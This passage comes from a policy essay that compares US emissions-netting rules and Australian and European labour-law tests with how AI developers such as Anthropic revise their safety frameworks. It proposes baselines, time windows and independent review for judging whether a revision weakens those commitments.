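| Cut in sulfur dioxide | −50 | No, different pollutant | 33 |

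The net increase is 33 tonnes, so the plant does not need the permit. Counting every change in nitrogen oxides would have given a net decrease of 12 tonnes, and the plant would have seemed to be getting cleaner.

The time window runs from five years before construction starts until the new emissions begin. A decrease must be enforceable in practice from the start of construction, and it must have "approximately the same qualitative significance for public health and welfare" as the increase. An owner can't reuse a decrease that the regulator relied on for an earlier permit still in effect.

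Owners get no credit for cutting emissions that were already illegal. If the boiler had emitted 35 tonnes while its own permit allowed only 28, the credit would be 28 tonnes. The net increase would be 40 tonnes, so the kiln would need the permit.

The calculation for the project itself may also include decreases, but the rules do not require those decreases to be enforceable. If the works replaced an old furnace as part of the kiln project and expected to save 25 tonnes, the project would add only 35 tonnes, and the owner would not have to do the stricter calculation. The EPA (2024), the federal environmental regulator, proposed requiring enforceability here too, but the rules in force in July 2026 did not include the change. Relying on a forecast is still a risk for the owner, because the permit requirement applies if the project turns out to cause a significant increase.

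### What safety frameworks lack

| | Australian agreements | European temporary work | American air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Award at the date of application | Earlier national law on fixed-term work | Average emissions over 24 months, excluding breaches |
| Losses that gains cannot offset | Another worker's loss | A fall below the agreed minimum | A rise in another pollutant or at another plant |
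| Period | Foreseeable work over the agreement's life | No fixed window, but later amendments count | From five years before construction until the new emissions begin |
| Who decides | Fair Work Commission | National court, guided by the Court of Justice | Owner calculates, regulator issues permits |

All three fix a baseline, though the American rule lets the owner pick any two consecutive years from the last ten (five for power plants), and picking the dirtiest makes the increase look smaller. Safety frameworks don't appear to fix any baseline for judging their own revisions. Assessors who compare a new text with past conduct could treat breaches as the American rule does. A developer that had neglected its promised tests would then get no credit for replacing them with an easier schedule that it keeps.

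Frameworks have few limits on offsetting losses with gains. Anthropic's promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its weapons thresholds sets a minimum, but only for that danger. The American conditions would have excluded much of what Anthropic added in February 2026. Its Roadmap goals would fail the enforceability test because they are not hard commitments. Its reports might pass that test where a law requires them, but an assessor would then have to argue that a report matters about as much for safety as a halt to training.

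A time window would help because developers often revise their frameworks. With a two-year window, an assessor judging Anthropic's February 2026 removal of its pause promise would also have counted the wider escape clause of October 2024. A rule against reusing credits would stop a developer from citing the same new reports to excuse two cuts.

The people whom frameworks name to approve revisions, such as Anthropic's board, work for the developer or direct it. California requires developers to publish a justification for a material change, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the framework got weaker. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess whether their frameworks are adequate, but an adequate framework can still be weaker than the one it replaced. The Australian tribunal rejected Coles's valuation of its own additions, but no outside body has a duty to do the same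 with an AI developer's.

### Where the comparison fails

The chance of a catastrophe is very hard to measure, unlike wages in dollars or pollution in tonnes. The American rules have a mild version of this difficulty, because someone has to judge whether a decrease in emissions matters about as much for health as the increase it offsets.

Applying the Australian tribunal's caution about unmeasured benefits to safety frameworks could make verdicts worse. At Coles, the losses were mostly wages, which were easy to calculate, and the doubtful items were gains. In a safety framework, the easily checked items are often gains, such as published reports, while the hardest to value may be the removal of a promise to stop training. An assessor who gave little weight to what she could not measure would therefore tend to favor the developer.

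Mistakes in employment agreements can also be corrected later. The Commonwealth Bank can pay a worker the shortfall plus 5%, and the Australian tribunal can reopen an agreement. No later payment makes up for a catastrophe, so a similar test for safety frameworks would have to be applied before a revision took effect. California's law, however, lets a developer justify a change after making it.

An Australian employer whose agreement fails the test still has to follow the award. AI developers have no comparable set of detailed minimum safeguards, because California's law leaves most of a framework's content to the company. If a regulator blocked every change that weakened a framework without first setting such a minimum, developers would have a reason to promise less from the start.
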